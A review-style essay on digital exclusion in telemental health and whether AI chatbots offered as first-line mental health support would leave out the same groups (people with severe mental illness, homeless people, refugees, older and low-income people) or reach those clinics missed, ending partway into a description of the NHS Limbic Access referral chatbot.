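# Digital exclusion in telemental health and in AI chatbots offered as first-line mental health support

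## Online-first care, digital exclusion and mental health chatbots

Telemental health is mental health care that a human clinician gives over video, telephone or text. It is called telepsychiatry when the clinician is a psychiatrist. AI chatbots offer support without a clinician. Both require a device, a connection and some confidence in using them, which not everyone has. When mental health services moved online in 2020, they failed to reach some groups of patients, and the same may happen as chatbots spread.

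### How remote care became the default

The British health department introduced remote appointments in 2012, according to *Primary care consultation modality and acute mental health service use in adults*, and their use grew slowly before 2020. Research from those years was encouraging, and some studies found video as good as meeting in person. But Schlief, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of the Evidence on What Works for Whom in Telemental Health*, point out that it mostly covered small, well-planned schemes with volunteer patients. Services therefore learned little from it about people who could not use a video link or did not want to.

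The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the UK's first lockdown followed on 23 March. *Remote consultations in mental health* (Goulding, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how many services went from rarely or never offering remote appointments to offering them routinely. *Impact of COVID-19 on telepsychiatry at the service and individual patient level* (Hong, Sheriff and colleagues, 2021) uses records from two trusts, the regional bodies that run services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Oxford Health had 4,685 remote appointments in February 2020 and 26,245 at the peak a few months later. At Southern Health the number rose from 7,117 to 24,987. Most of these were phone calls. Between April and September, video made up an average of 30.5% of remote appointments at Oxford Health and 7.6% at Southern Health.

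The switch to remote care extended to patients with severe mental illness, mainly psychosis and bipolar disorder. In South-East England, their face-to-face contacts fell by about 1,200 a week, or about 70%, as soon as lockdown began, while remote contacts rose by about 900 a week, according to *The early impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on patients*. The total number of contacts showed no clear change at that point. This is reassuring about the amount of care, but a steady total can hide a change in who receives it.

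In the United States, Lo, Rae and colleagues (2022), in *Telehealth Has Played an Outsized Role Meeting Mental Health Needs*, used records from clinics and hospitals that run Epic's software. Remote visits rose from under 1% of outpatient visits for mental health and substance use to 40% between March and August 2020. A year later the share was still 36%, while in the rest of outpatient care it had dropped from 11% to 5%. UN News' *COVID-19 disrupting critical mental health services, WHO warns* (2020) reported that about 70% of the 130 countries in a WHO survey had turned to telemedicine or teletherapy by the summer of 2020, with large gaps between richer and poorer countries. The survey counted any remote contact, including an ordinary phone call.

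Remote care has since declined but not disappeared. Healthcare Dive reported in February 2026 that, according to Epic's data, just over 26% of American mental health visits in October 2025 were remote, a higher share than in any other field. HealthDay's *Use of telehealth much greater for mental health* (2026) gives a share of over 45%, from a national survey of patients covering 2021 to 2023. The earlier dates explain part of the gap. Epic's records may also omit visits to separate online therapy companies, a limitation that Lo and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis.

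Online-first care is narrower than telemental health. It is a service whose default entrance is digital, with in-person care as the exception or a later step. A patient who now talks by phone to a nurse she has known for years is getting telemental health care, but not online-first care, because she didn't have to go through a website to find the nurse. *How digital health risks recreating the isolation it aims to solve* (Jerjes, Harding and colleagues, 2025) describes British general practice moving towards online booking, patient portals and "total triage", in which staff sort every request for help, often from an online form, before anyone gets an appointment.

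The British government plans to make the NHS App the "digital front door" for mental health, Zubir Ahmed, a junior health minister, told Parliament in February 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services*, 2026). At the time, eight trusts let mental health patients manage appointments in the app, and 18 more had funding to do the same. But NHS England's guidance, *Inclusive digital healthcare*, tells services to keep offering non-digital care alongside digital care.

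### Three layers of digital exclusion

Researchers do not agree on a definition of digital exclusion. The most useful definition for mental health care is a broad one that includes anyone who cannot use online services because they lack a device, a connection, money, skills, a private place or trust. Some surveys use a cruder measure and count only people who have not used the internet in the past three months. This misses people who send messages every day but could not manage a video appointment.

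*Mapping Inequities in Digital Health Technology* (Davies, 2023) distinguishes between access, use and engagement. *Digital Exclusion Among Mental Health Service Users* (Greer, Robotham and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 20 digitally excluded mental health patients in south London, which provide an example of each.

Access means having the device, the connection and the money to pay for them. One interviewee, a 39-year-old man, lived in a house split into studios where the rules did not allow him to install broadband. Use means having the skill to work the technology. A 57-year-old man said of the internet, "I just can't get my head around it." He had once gone to a weekly computer group but forgot each lesson by the next. Engagement means being willing to use the technology. Some people own a phone and know how to work it but still decline a digital health service. The closest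 example among the interviewees was a 59-year-old man who saw no benefit in the technology for himself and said "it's just a machine".

These problems overlap, and few people have only one of them. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 said that lack of knowledge kept them off the internet, 13 had security worries, 12 lacked money or credit, and five did not want to use the technology. A free phone would have helped only some of them. Illness can also change a person's ability to use technology. One man doubted that he could use a computer during a relapse, and a woman said she came out of long hospital stays to find apps she had never heard of. The British digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation therefore treats exclusion as a spectrum in *Mitigating risks of digital exclusion in health systems*.

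Researchers know least about engagement. Davies pooled 22 reviews of digital health care generally and found consistent differences in access and use, for instance by ethnicity and by whether patients spoke English, but no clear evidence either way on engagement. There is therefore little evidence for confident claims that a group "does not want" digital care. Some people who are unwilling to use it may be tired of being pushed online. An 80-year-old in the London interviews had noticed banks and other organisations steering him online, and expected that people like him would become so few that "they're disregarded".

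### Being shut out and being served worse

Online-first care can exclude a patient altogether, or give them worse care than they would have had in person.

Digital exclusion affected some people at high risk from COVID-19 in the first months of the pandemic, when the UK government sent them a letter containing web links to sources of support. *Use of the Internet and Digital Devices* estimates that between 150,000 and 175,000 of the recipients had no internet access.

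Attendance figures can't show whether remote care is worse. Patients with dementia at Oxford Health missed 3.9% of their remote appointments, compared with 17.2% of their in-person ones. But Hong and colleagues caution that nobody had established whether the remote consultations did any good, since confusion or poor hearing can make it difficult to follow a clinician on a screen. Patients in the diagnostic group that includes dementia also got worse between 2019 and 2020 on a clinician-rated scale, though the pandemic itself may well account for that.

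*Impact of Remote Appointments on the Outcomes of Community Mental Health Nurses* raises the possibility that some British patients dropped out because they were moved to phone appointments at the first lockdown and could not switch to video for lack of a camera, internet access or skill.

The distinction matters for chatbots because user counts measure only access. If a million more people start using a chatbot, fewer people are excluded from it, but the count doesn't show whether the support is any good or what they would have had otherwise. Just and Elvevåg (2026) raise both concerns in *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care*. They worry that digital tools mostly suit people who have skills and money and speak a majority language, and that people with the least access to human care may end up with a substitute that wasn't designed for them.

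### The kinds of chatbot

*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) broadly defines a chatbot as a program that imitates human conversation. Chatbots date from the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA. The program looked for a keyword in what the user typed and turned it into a prompt. If the user mentioned problems with their mother, ELIZA asked to hear more about her. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* recounts that people found ELIZA comforting even though it understood nothing, which surprised Weizenbaum.

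Scripted chatbots descend from ELIZA. They follow a decision tree or match keywords to prewritten replies, so a clinician can check everything the program might output before any patient sees it. However, they often fail to match unusual or ambiguous messages and respond with a generic phrase of comfort. Some later programs use machine learning to choose among the prewritten replies, which improves the matching a little while keeping the set of replies fixed.

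Chatbots that run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, compose a new reply each time. They handle long and emotional messages far better than scripted chatbots do, but no one reads their replies before they arrive unless the developers arrange it. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) reports that in the trial of Therabot, a language-model chatbot from Dartmouth College, clinicians reviewed every message before it reached the 210 participants. Few people who talk to a chatbot at home have anyone reviewing its messages. The same review notes that the app for Woebot, a scripted program many saw as the first therapy chatbot, closed in 2025, and that its competitor Wysa now combines scripts with generated text.

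Purpose-built chatbots, such as Woebot and Therabot, are designed to support mental health, whether they use a script or a language model. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions on any subject, and people also talk to them about their troubles. Some chatbots do not fit clearly into either group. Character.ai, a site where people talk to invented characters, hosted one called "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment), which reportedly had nearly 20 million chats.

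A purpose-built mental health chatbot can be certified as a medical device, while general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not meant for clinical use and have no such approval. A trial of a purpose-built chatbot cannot show that ChatGPT has the same effect on its users.

### How people come to a chatbot

Some people choose to use a chatbot. In October, Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reported a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, who had seen a 49% rise in a year in the number of patients using AI for support. The figure comes from practitioners rather than patients, and it covers only people who already had a practitioner and were using AI in addition to human support.

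Others go to a chatbot because a service sends them. In its June 2025 press release *Boost to mental health services from thousands of extra staff*, the British government raised the possibility of "AI-driven virtual support as a first resource" in the NHS App. The 10 Year Health Plan that followed includes virtual therapists that would be available around the clock for people with mild or moderate needs, according to *Government announces 10 Year Health Plan*, a summary by the UK Council for Psychotherapy.

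In an answer to Parliament, Ahmed said that NHS Talking Therapies, the main English service for anxiety and depression, already delivers 7% of its treatments through approved digital tools. He also described rapid adoption of AI tools that help to assess new patients. Those assessment tools lead to a human service, whereas a virtual therapist may be the whole service.

The remaining people use a chatbot because they can find nothing else. They may be on a waiting list, unable to pay, or far from any clinic. For them the chatbot is first-line support, meaning the first help a person is offered or finds, and it may also be their only help. Usage figures don't separate them from people who choose a chatbot when they have other options. Someone who opens ChatGPT at two in the morning counts the same whether she has a therapist or has never managed to get one.

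### What a video appointment and a text chat require

A video appointment and a typed conversation with a chatbot ask for different things.

| | Video appointment with a clinician | Text chat with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Phone, tablet or computer with a camera and microphone | Phone, tablet or computer that runs the app or web page |
| Connection | Steady enough for live picture and sound throughout | Enough for short messages; a break does little harm |
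| Time | A slot that the service has available | Any hour |
| Place | Somewhere to speak aloud unheard | Somewhere to type unseen |
| Skills | Joining the call; speaking a language the clinician shares, or having an interpreter | Reading and typing in a language the chatbot handles; judging the answer |
| Way in | Registration with a service, often a referral | Often an account with a company |
| Other end | A clinician with professional duties | A program |

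Unlike video calls and chatbots, phone calls don't need the internet. They also need no camera or typing, and they made up most of the remote care at Oxford Health and Southern Health in 2020. Someone with an old handset could talk to a nurse this way but could not open a chatbot app.

### The question and three views of it

Views differ on whether offering a chatbot as the first or only support harms the same people whom telemental health left out. The carry-over view is that it does, because chatbots will leave out the same people for much the same reasons. The wider-reach view is that chatbots reach people whom telemental health and clinics missed, such as a homeless person who has a phone but no therapist. The replacement view is that the main harm is to people who get a chatbot in place of a clinician, however easily they can use it. The last two views can both be true of one person,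 if a chatbot reaches her and then becomes the reason that no clinician does.

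## Who was left out of telemental health

The carry-over view depends on who missed out on telemental health. Researchers have mainly studied this by asking patients whether they use the internet or by counting who has remote appointments. The two methods can give different answers, because someone without internet can still talk to a nurse by phone, and a patient who is online all day may never hear from their clinic that video is available.

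### Mental health patients in England

The most detailed British figures on mental health patients come from the East London NHS Foundation Trust, which treats people in east London, Luton and Bedfordshire. *Promoting Digital Access Amongst people using mental health services*, by Wright, Barlow and colleagues, reports a survey of adults who had used the trust's mental health services in the previous three months. The survey received 1,608 replies to 29,056 invitations, a response rate of 5.5%. Among respondents in specialist care, 19.0% had not used the internet for three months, compared with 0.8% (four of 522) in the trust's primary-care talking therapies service.

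With so few replies, the 19% depends heavily on who chose to answer. The trust emailed everyone whose address it had and posted paper questionnaires to everyone over 65, everyone without an email address and a fifth of the younger outpatients. The postal mailing probably pushes the figure up, because it went mostly to the people most likely to be offline. Leaving out people who were in hospital at the time probably pushes it down, as does the 15-minute questionnaire, which is likely to put off people who read little English or struggle to concentrate. The true figure for specialist patients could therefore be higher or lower than 19%.

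The contrast between the two services is more reliable, since it would take a very large bias to produce 19% against 0.8%. But it doesn't show that needing specialist care keeps people offline, because the specialist patients were also older (median age between 45 and 55, compared with 25 to 34) and had lower incomes (median household income of £10,000 to £15,000 a year, compared with £30,000 to £40,000).

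Across both services, some groups were much more likely to be offline:

| Characteristic | Offline, with the characteristic | Offline, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning disability | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| Psychosis | 25.1% | 8.0% |
| Visual impairment | 21.1% | 11.4% |
| Male (compared with female) | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Bipolar disorder | 16.9% | 11.6% |

Wright and colleagues made these comparisons one at a time, so the effects overlap. Income was also strongly linked to being offline. Of the offline patients who stated their income, 92% had less than £20,000 a year, compared with 45% of those who went online daily. Almost a third of all respondents skipped the question. The share of patients offline rose with age, more steeply than in the general population except among the over-75s. In national data, people from ethnic minorities are less likely to be offline than white people, but the trust's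 patients showed no such pattern.

Patients also faced obstacles other than technology. About a fifth of respondents said they had no privacy at home for online treatment, and nearly half of the specialist patients said nobody had offered them a video consultation or video therapy, although the trust was promoting both. For some patients, staying offline was a way to keep seeing a clinician in person. When the researchers discussed the results with people who used the services, some said they feared that accepting one digital service would mean losing the right to refuse the next.

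A team led from the University of York questioned 367 people with severe mental illness across England in its first survey, between July and December 2020. *Use of the Internet and Digital Devices* reports that 61.6% of them were using the internet only a little or not at all for everyday tasks. Age and diagnosis made the most difference. The odds of using the internet "a lot" were about six times as high for people aged 18 to 30 as for people over 65, and nearly four times as high for people with bipolar disorder as for people with psychosis.

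Neighbourhood deprivation made no significant difference in the York survey, but this does not necessarily contradict the East London finding on income. The York researchers used the deprivation score of each person's postcode, not their household income, so someone living on benefits in a prosperous area would count as not deprived. They also adjusted for age and diagnosis.

Spanakis, Lorimer and colleagues (2023), in *Digital health literacy and digital engagement*, followed the same group until February 2022. The share using the internet for at least some daily activities rose from 65.8% in 2020 to 80.8% in early 2021, then levelled off at 82.2%. Many people with severe mental illness who were offline at the start of the pandemic therefore got online fairly quickly.

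The final figure is probably too high for the group as a whole. Only 177 of the original 367 people answered the third survey, and those who stayed were better connected to begin with. About 60% of the full group were using the internet in 2020, compared with 65.8% of those who stayed. Being online also didn't guarantee that people could do what they needed to there. In the last survey, 42.5% said a lack of digital skills or access had stopped them from doing something they needed or wanted to do, such as ordering a repeat prescription or dealing with council tax.

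### Homeless people

Surveys like these include few homeless people. In East London, only about 1% of respondents lived in a hostel or had no fixed address. Zahir, Yip and colleagues (2023), in *I Needed for You to See What I’m Talking About*, interviewed 37 older adults in Oakland, California, between July and September 2020. All had been homeless when they joined a long-running study. By the time of the interviews, 14 had housing, 11 were in hotel rooms used as emergency shelter, and 12 were living in vehicles, motels, a shelter or on the street. Their median income was $986 a month. The researchers selected only people who had a phone.

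Most of the 37 people did not mention having any remote care. Those who did mostly had phone calls, since few owned a device that could handle video. They disliked seeing a doctor remotely about physical problems but were generally positive about remote mental health care. One woman, who had known her therapist for 20 years, called remote therapy "a lesser experience, but still it's been very helpful".

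However, everyone who received remote mental health care had known their clinician before the pandemic. Of the 12 homeless people who were not in a hotel room, only one was getting any mental health care. Lending people a better device, as the American veterans' health service did with tablets, could have made video possible for them but would not by itself have given them a therapist.

This small study shows that having a phone was not enough for homeless people to find a therapist. It dates from a period when clinics everywhere were disrupted, and it has no comparison with earlier years, so it can't show that remote care made finding one harder.

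According to Brown University's *Growth in telemedicine has not improved mental health care access* (2026), American mental health specialists who used telemedicine more saw 3.6 percentage points fewer new patients. The modest gains in care at a distance came mainly from existing patients who had moved far away and kept their clinician. This suggests one reason some people were left out. If remote appointments make it easier for existing patients to stay, specialists have fewer hours left for people without a clinician.

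### Refugees and people with limited English

Hardly any studies have counted how many refugees telemental health missed. The best overview, *Access to Virtual Mental Healthcare and Support for Refugee and Immigrant Groups* (Hynie, Oda and colleagues, 2023), draws on a search of six databases and covers 44 papers, many of them about immigrants in general. It also goes beyond telemental health, because the most common service in it was a self-guided web or phone program, often with little or no clinician contact.

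Participants mostly liked these services and found them helpful. Video had the clear advantage of connecting patients to therapists who spoke their language when none lived nearby. Patients in a Danish program felt this made up for the technical problems.

Studies of telemental health tended to select people who could already use the technology. Several accepted only participants who had a device and an internet connection, and others required participants to be able to read or use a touch screen. Many excluded people with psychosis, very severe depression or a risk of suicide. Some studies supplied what participants lacked, such as phone credit, a staff member to set up the equipment, or a clinic room with the equipment already set up. But phone vouchers for refugee women in Australia did not always last, and people who had been in detention could find the small office rooms used for video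 calls distressing.

Hynie and colleagues acknowledge that this research probably misses the people facing the greatest obstacles. Its good results therefore apply to refugees who had a phone, could read and had someone to help them, and do not show how many refugees were left out.

More evidence exists on language, although it concerns health care in general. Huang, Geracitano and colleagues (2025), in *How limited english proficiency impacts patient engagement with telemedicine*, reviewed 17 American studies of patients with limited English proficiency, defined as speaking another language and speaking English less than "very well". The studies identified these patients in different ways, such as by preferred language or need for an interpreter.

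Five of the seven studies that measured how many patients used telemedicine at all found lower use among people with limited English. Five of the seven that compared remote visits with in-person ones found that people with limited English were less likely to have remote visits. All seven studies that separated video from phone calls found that patients with limited English used video less. At clinics in Oregon, the odds of having a video visit instead of a phone call were one-fifth as high for patients who preferred Spanish as for English speakers.

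The exceptions hint at what a service can change. A large New England health system that had started using telemedicine before the pandemic found slightly higher use among patients who preferred a language other than English. In a Californian study of primary care, patients who needed an interpreter used video less overall, but the difference almost disappeared among patients who had already had a video visit (47.2% chose video again, compared with 49.1% of English speakers). The first video call may be the main obstacle, or the people who managed one may already have had better devices or a relative to help them.

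Huang and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality, and most of it dates from the pandemic. None of the 17 studies was specifically about mental health care, where a language barrier may matter more because the treatment is largely talking.

### Older people and people on low incomes

In the United States, about 12% of young adults received psychotherapy in 2021, compared with 8% of middle-aged people and 5% of seniors, according to HealthDay's *As 'Teletherapy' Takes Hold, Nearly 12% of Young Adults Now Undergo Psychotherapy*. Nearly 40% of all the adults in therapy had at least one remote session. Connect with Care's *Trends in Outpatient Psychotherapy Among Adults in the US* reports that people with higher incomes, college degrees and jobs were more likely to use remote therapy. A systematic review summarised by CHCS, an American health policy organisation, found that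 older, rural and Black people were less likely to use telehealth for mental health or addiction.

The evidence on telemedicine in general looks different. Chang, Penfold and Berkman (2024), in *Patient Characteristics and Telemedicine Use in the US, 2022*, analysed a national survey of 5,437 adults who had seen a health professional in the past year. They found that income, education and race did not significantly predict who used telemedicine, or who had video visits rather than only phone calls. Of the adults surveyed, 43% had used telemedicine, and 70% of those users had at least one video visit.

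The type of visit did differ by age, insurance and internet use. Among telemedicine users, the odds of having only phone calls were 3.6 times as high for people aged 75 or over as for people under 35, and about twice as high for people aged 65 to 74. The odds were 2.8 times as high for uninsured people as for insured people, and about twice as high for people who did not use the internet as for those who did.

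This challenges the idea that remote care always favours the well-off, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Chang and colleagues adjusted for insurance and internet use. That is a reasonable way to separate the factors, but poverty is one of the main reasons people lack insurance or internet, so the adjustment removes part of its effect. The estimate for income is also imprecise. People in households with less than $35,000 a year had 1.54 times the odds of phone-only care compared with those on $75,000 or more, but the margin of error ran from slightly lower odds to 2.6 times the odds, which is compatible with no difference or a large one. The survey analysis also excluded people who received no health care that year.

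Mental health care may be more unequal than other care. In late 2025, AJMC, an American journal on managed care, reported on a study of outpatient mental health care by the psychiatrist Mark Olfson and his colleagues, who found that the use of telemental health care differed by income, education, employment, insurance and region. Their study is more relevant here than a survey of telemedicine in general, in which a large share of visits were for minor illnesses or for managing chronic conditions.

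### Did the gap widen?

The differences by income and language above all come from a single period, so they cannot show whether remote care widened inequality, as people often say it did. To show that a gap grew, researchers need the same measure at two or more dates. They also have to decide whether to compare groups by ratio or by percentage points, because a gap can grow in one and shrink in the other.

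Huang and colleagues report two studies of language and telehealth use that drew on the same California state survey. In 2015–2018, 4.8% of people with limited English had used telehealth in the past year, compared with 12.3% of people who spoke English well. The odds of using it were 0.36 times as high for people with limited English, or 0.56 after adjustment for other differences. In 2021 the figure was 0.63, so the relative gap seems to have shrunk. But telehealth use had risen sharply in the meantime, so the absolute gap may well have grown. If, say, 40% of fluent speakers used it in 2021, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean that about 30% of people with limited English did, a gap of ten percentage points compared with seven and a half before.

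The gap in internet use between people with severe mental illness and the general population in England almost certainly narrowed. *Use of the Internet and Digital Devices* cites a pre-pandemic study in which digital exclusion among people with psychosis fell from 30% to 18.3% over five years. In the York team's surveys, 39.5% of participants were not using the internet in 2020, compared with 5% of the general population. By the winter of 2021–22, the figures were 18% and 7%. Spanakis and colleagues warn that the survey participants and the general population answered different questions, and that the loss of less connected participants exaggerates the improvement. But many of those who stayed in the study also went online, so the drop is unlikely to be only an artefact.

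The best evidence that gaps in access widened concerns psychotherapy in the United States. *Trends in Outpatient Psychotherapy Among Adults in the US* (Olfson, McClellan and colleagues, 2025) used annual national household survey data from 2018 to 2021. The share of adults in psychotherapy rose from 6.5% to 8.5%, according to Columbia Mailman School, where Olfson works. According to Connect with Care, the increase was significant among younger adults, college graduates, people with higher incomes, people with private insurance, and those in mild or moderate distress. It was not significant among older adults, people with less education, people with lower incomes, those with public insurance or none, or those in serious distress, who presumably needed therapy most.

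These results fit the claim that inequality grew while therapy was moving online, but they don't prove that the move caused it. The researchers compared yearly snapshots of the population and had no comparison group without teletherapy, and many other things changed between 2018 and 2021. A rise is also harder to detect in a small group, so "no significant increase" doesn't rule out a gain. Olfson is cautious too, saying that the gains may be unequal "despite or maybe because of the growth of teletherapy".

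Records from one large American health system suggest that the gap in care between patients from wealthy and poor neighbourhoods was growing before telehealth became common. A team led by Johns Hopkins researchers studied patients with depression in Maryland from 2016 to 2024. Patients from wealthy neighbourhoods were more likely than those from poor ones to use telehealth for their mental health between mid-2021 and mid-2024, Patient Care Online (2025) reports. But the amount of care going to patients from wealthier areas was already growing faster between 2016 and 2019, when hardly any patients in the study used telehealth.

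"Widened" fairly describes access to psychotherapy in the United States between 2018 and 2021, but not internet use among people with severe mental illness in England. Remote care may have contributed to the US change, but this is unproven. None of the British studies above tracked the use of remote mental health care by income or language over time, so the question remains open for Britain.

### What happened to patients' mental health

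Most of this research measures access. Much less of it asks whether patients got better.

*Implementation of Telemental Health Services Before COVID-19* (Barnett, Goulding and colleagues, 2021) combined 19 earlier reviews, 15 of which looked at how well treatment worked. Video appeared to be about as effective as meeting in person, at least in the short term, although most of the reviews were of low quality. The reviews contained little evidence on how many people were digitally excluded or how to include them.

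*Impact of Remote Appointments on the Outcomes of Community Mental Health Nurses* covers 1,634 referrals to ten nurses in an English primary care service before, during and after the pandemic restrictions. Patients who finished treatment improved about as much on average after the restrictions as before them, even though most care was now at least partly remote. But results differed widely by format. The dropout rate was 17% for patients who had only video appointments, 20% for those seen only in person, 37% for those who had a mix of phone and video, and 47% for those who had only phone calls. After adjustment for age, sex and how ill patients were at the start, phone-only treatment was also linked to roughly half the odds of reliable improvement, meaning a fall in depression or anxiety scores too large to be measurement error.

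This doesn't show that phone calls are bad treatment, because nobody assigned patients to a format at random. Many dropped out when the first lockdown began, and the people who ended up on the phone may have been poorer or more unwell than those who could use video. The Oakland interviews show that phone therapy can go well, though those patients already knew their therapists. Still, if people who can't manage video are moved to the phone and then do worse, they needed extra help, whatever the reason.

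In the York team's first survey, people who used the internet a lot in 2020 had nearly twice the odds of reporting that their mental health had got worse since the pandemic began, compared with people who used it little or not at all. Being online may have made them feel worse, or people who felt worse may have gone online to look for company or help. The survey measured internet use and mental health at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

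## Two opposite predictions: the same people left out, or the left-out reached

People who hold the carry-over view think telemental health missed patients mainly because those patients lacked equipment and skills. People who hold the wider-reach view put more weight on the shortage of clinicians, which a chatbot could ease by talking to many people at once.

### Why the same people might lose again

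The argument for the carry-over view runs as follows:

1. Using a chatbot takes a device, a connection, the ability to read and type, and enough trust to tell it something private.
2. These are scarcest among the people who most need mental health care.
3. When a service makes a digital route its default, money and attention move away from its other entrances.
4. People who can't use the digital route therefore end up with less help than before.

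A chatbot clearly makes these demands. *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response* describes group discussions in Malawi about a chatbot for epidemics. Participants pointed out two problems unrelated to whether people liked the chatbot: most villagers had no smartphone, and the chatbot worked only in Chichewa and English, which put speakers of other languages at a disadvantage.

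Rajan (2026), in *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure*, argues that chatbots are becoming part of public health infrastructure, alongside water systems and vaccination programmes, so planners should ask whom they work for as well as whether they work. Rajan expects the gaps in broadband, devices, skills, language and trust that limited telemedicine to limit chatbots too. Developers also test chatbots mostly in English and in well-resourced settings, so the answers may be less reliable for the people with the greatest unmet need. A health system could then pay less per contact while most of the benefit goes to people already well served by digital tools.

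Some of the references in this opinion article do not support its claims. It cites a book chapter on copyright protection in cloud computing for the claim that access to broadband and devices is unequal. The telemental health studies support that claim much better.

Poverty and fear can keep people away even when the technology is available. For *Accessibility to Primary Care Services for Immigrants Experiencing Homelessness in England*, Namata (2026) interviewed 30 homeless immigrants, mostly asylum seekers and refugees, and 30 people who work with them, such as GPs (family doctors) and charity staff. One mother would not spend any of her £35 allowance on phone credit while she had a son to feed: "The network is not even a priority, food is the priority." Another woman had never gone to a GP because she expected the surgery to pass her details to the Home Office, the department that runs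 immigration control. A chatbot that began by asking for her name and address would probably put her off too, even if she had a good phone and plenty of data.

These interviews were about seeing a GP, not about chatbots, and they may be several years old, since ethics approval was given in October 2021. Namata held them all in English by phone or video call, so the study probably missed the people with the greatest difficulties.

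Getting everyone online would not remove the inequality. *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity* (Norz, Beeck and Ammenwerth, 2026) draws on research that looks beyond gaps in access and skills to unequal benefits, where two people use the same tool and one gets much less out of it. It also cites evidence that less privileged groups are slower to take up digital health tools and less likely to keep using them. If the same is true of chatbots, counting everyone who has ever tried one will understate the gap. Of the 22 studies of bias in medical AI in the review, 19 mention barriers such as poor digital skills or hard-to-use software. But Norz and colleagues warn that research in this field often infers the effect on patients from indirect signs instead of measuring it.

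The claim about money and attention is the most important, because without it the excluded people only miss out on a benefit, but it is also the least documented. In *Digital by default, exclusion by design*, written for FEANTSA, a European federation of organisations that work with homeless people, Barbu warns that chatbots and automated triage may increasingly stand between patients and care. One asylum seeker told Namata that he used to phone his GP surgery for an appointment but now had to book online at seven in the evening, which took a phone and data. This is a clear example of a patient losing a way to reach care, but neither Barbu nor Namata measures how often it happens.

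If the carry-over view is right, chatbot users should be younger, better educated and more often employed, like the people who took up remote therapy. Homeless people would use chatbots less than housed people in similar distress, and would stop whenever their phone credit ran out. Refugees would use them mainly if they could read well and spoke a widely supported language.

The gap would probably be widest for older people. Among Americans who had remote care, those over 75 were far more likely than young adults to have had only phone calls, so a service that replaced its phone line with a chatbot would take away the form of remote care that suited them best. People on low incomes would be less likely to start using chatbots and would give up sooner. All four groups would get less help overall wherever a chatbot replaced a phone line or reception desk.

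### Why chatbots might reach people whom clinics missed

The prediction that digital support will reach people now left out starts from how few people get treatment. According to Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026), only about half of people with common mental health problems receive any, and it is still mostly medication. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, cites clinical experts in its *Committee discussion* who estimate that about 670,000 people a year get a course of treatment from NHS Talking Therapies, around 13% of those with anxiety or depression.

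Telemental health could do little about the shortage of clinicians, because a video appointment takes as much of a clinician's time as an in-person one. On the view that chatbots will reach the people telemental health left out, this shortage is why people in the Oakland interviews could have a phone but no therapist.

Chatbots also need no appointment and cost little or nothing to use. Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, asked 23 mental health clinicians, most of them Australian, to rate 18 statements about chatbots on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The clinicians agreed most strongly that support in many languages (average 3.87) and reminders about therapy homework would be beneficial. Round-the-clock availability scored 3.70, and they also tended to agree that chatbots would make support more accessible and affordable. One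 mentioned long waits for a psychologist in rural areas, and another said young people were more used to texting than to calling or meeting face to face.

These are clinicians' expectations, not patients' experiences, but the mechanisms are plausible. A refugee may find a program that handles her language long before she finds a therapist who speaks it. Text also needs less data than video. Participants in the Malawi discussions saw the chatbot's use of WhatsApp as an advantage, because most people there with a smartphone could already afford a WhatsApp data bundle.

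Shame may be the most important obstacle that chatbots remove, because better equipment doesn't reduce it. A project worker told Namata that the men in one ethnic community would not admit to depression because they felt they had to be strong, even when living on the street. A man who won't admit depression to a GP might admit it to a chatbot.

Some research supports this idea. In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a US survey, only wanting to avoid the label of mental illness significantly predicted greater chatbot use among distressed people. The respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the survey doesn't cover people who are offline. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in North West England, bisexual and gender-minority patients preferred referring themselves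 to going through a GP, partly because it was anonymous and nobody judged them. Newton reports that one sceptical member of the British Psychological Society worried that people turn to AI because it feels "safer", and that this could leave them more isolated.

Some clinicians in the Australian study doubted that chatbots would be accessible to everyone. One mentioned older people without a smartphone or computer, and another mentioned clients dealing with trauma, social disadvantage and homelessness. Barbu is more optimistic about homeless people. She thinks they are not inherently digitally excluded, though they may use digital services differently. Rajan agrees it is a legitimate concern that strict rules could slow down useful chatbots in places where any accessible guidance is better than none.

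If the wider-reach view is right, a large share of chatbot users would never have had a therapist, and people with poor access to care would use chatbots at least as much as people with good access. Homeless people who have a phone would use them about as much as housed people in similar distress. Refugees would use them in their own languages, and so would some men who avoid clinics out of shame. People on low incomes would turn to them because therapy is expensive or the wait is long, so uninsured Americans would use them more than insured Americans with the same symptoms.

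Older people are the group that most challenges the prediction that chatbots will reach those left out. The clinicians' doubts suggest small gains at best among older people, mostly for those who already send messages every day. A supporter of the prediction could accept this and still expect chatbots to reach far more people than they miss.

### The NHS self-referral chatbot

The best evidence for the wider-reach view comes from Limbic Access, a chatbot that helps people refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies but doesn't treat them. Made by the British company Limbic, it appears on the services' websites. It asks for people's contact details, checks whether they are eligible and takes them through standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*. The answers go into the patient's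 referral record, which the clinician can read before the assessment. Human therapists still provide the therapy, mostly in person or by phone (Sin, 2024, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*).

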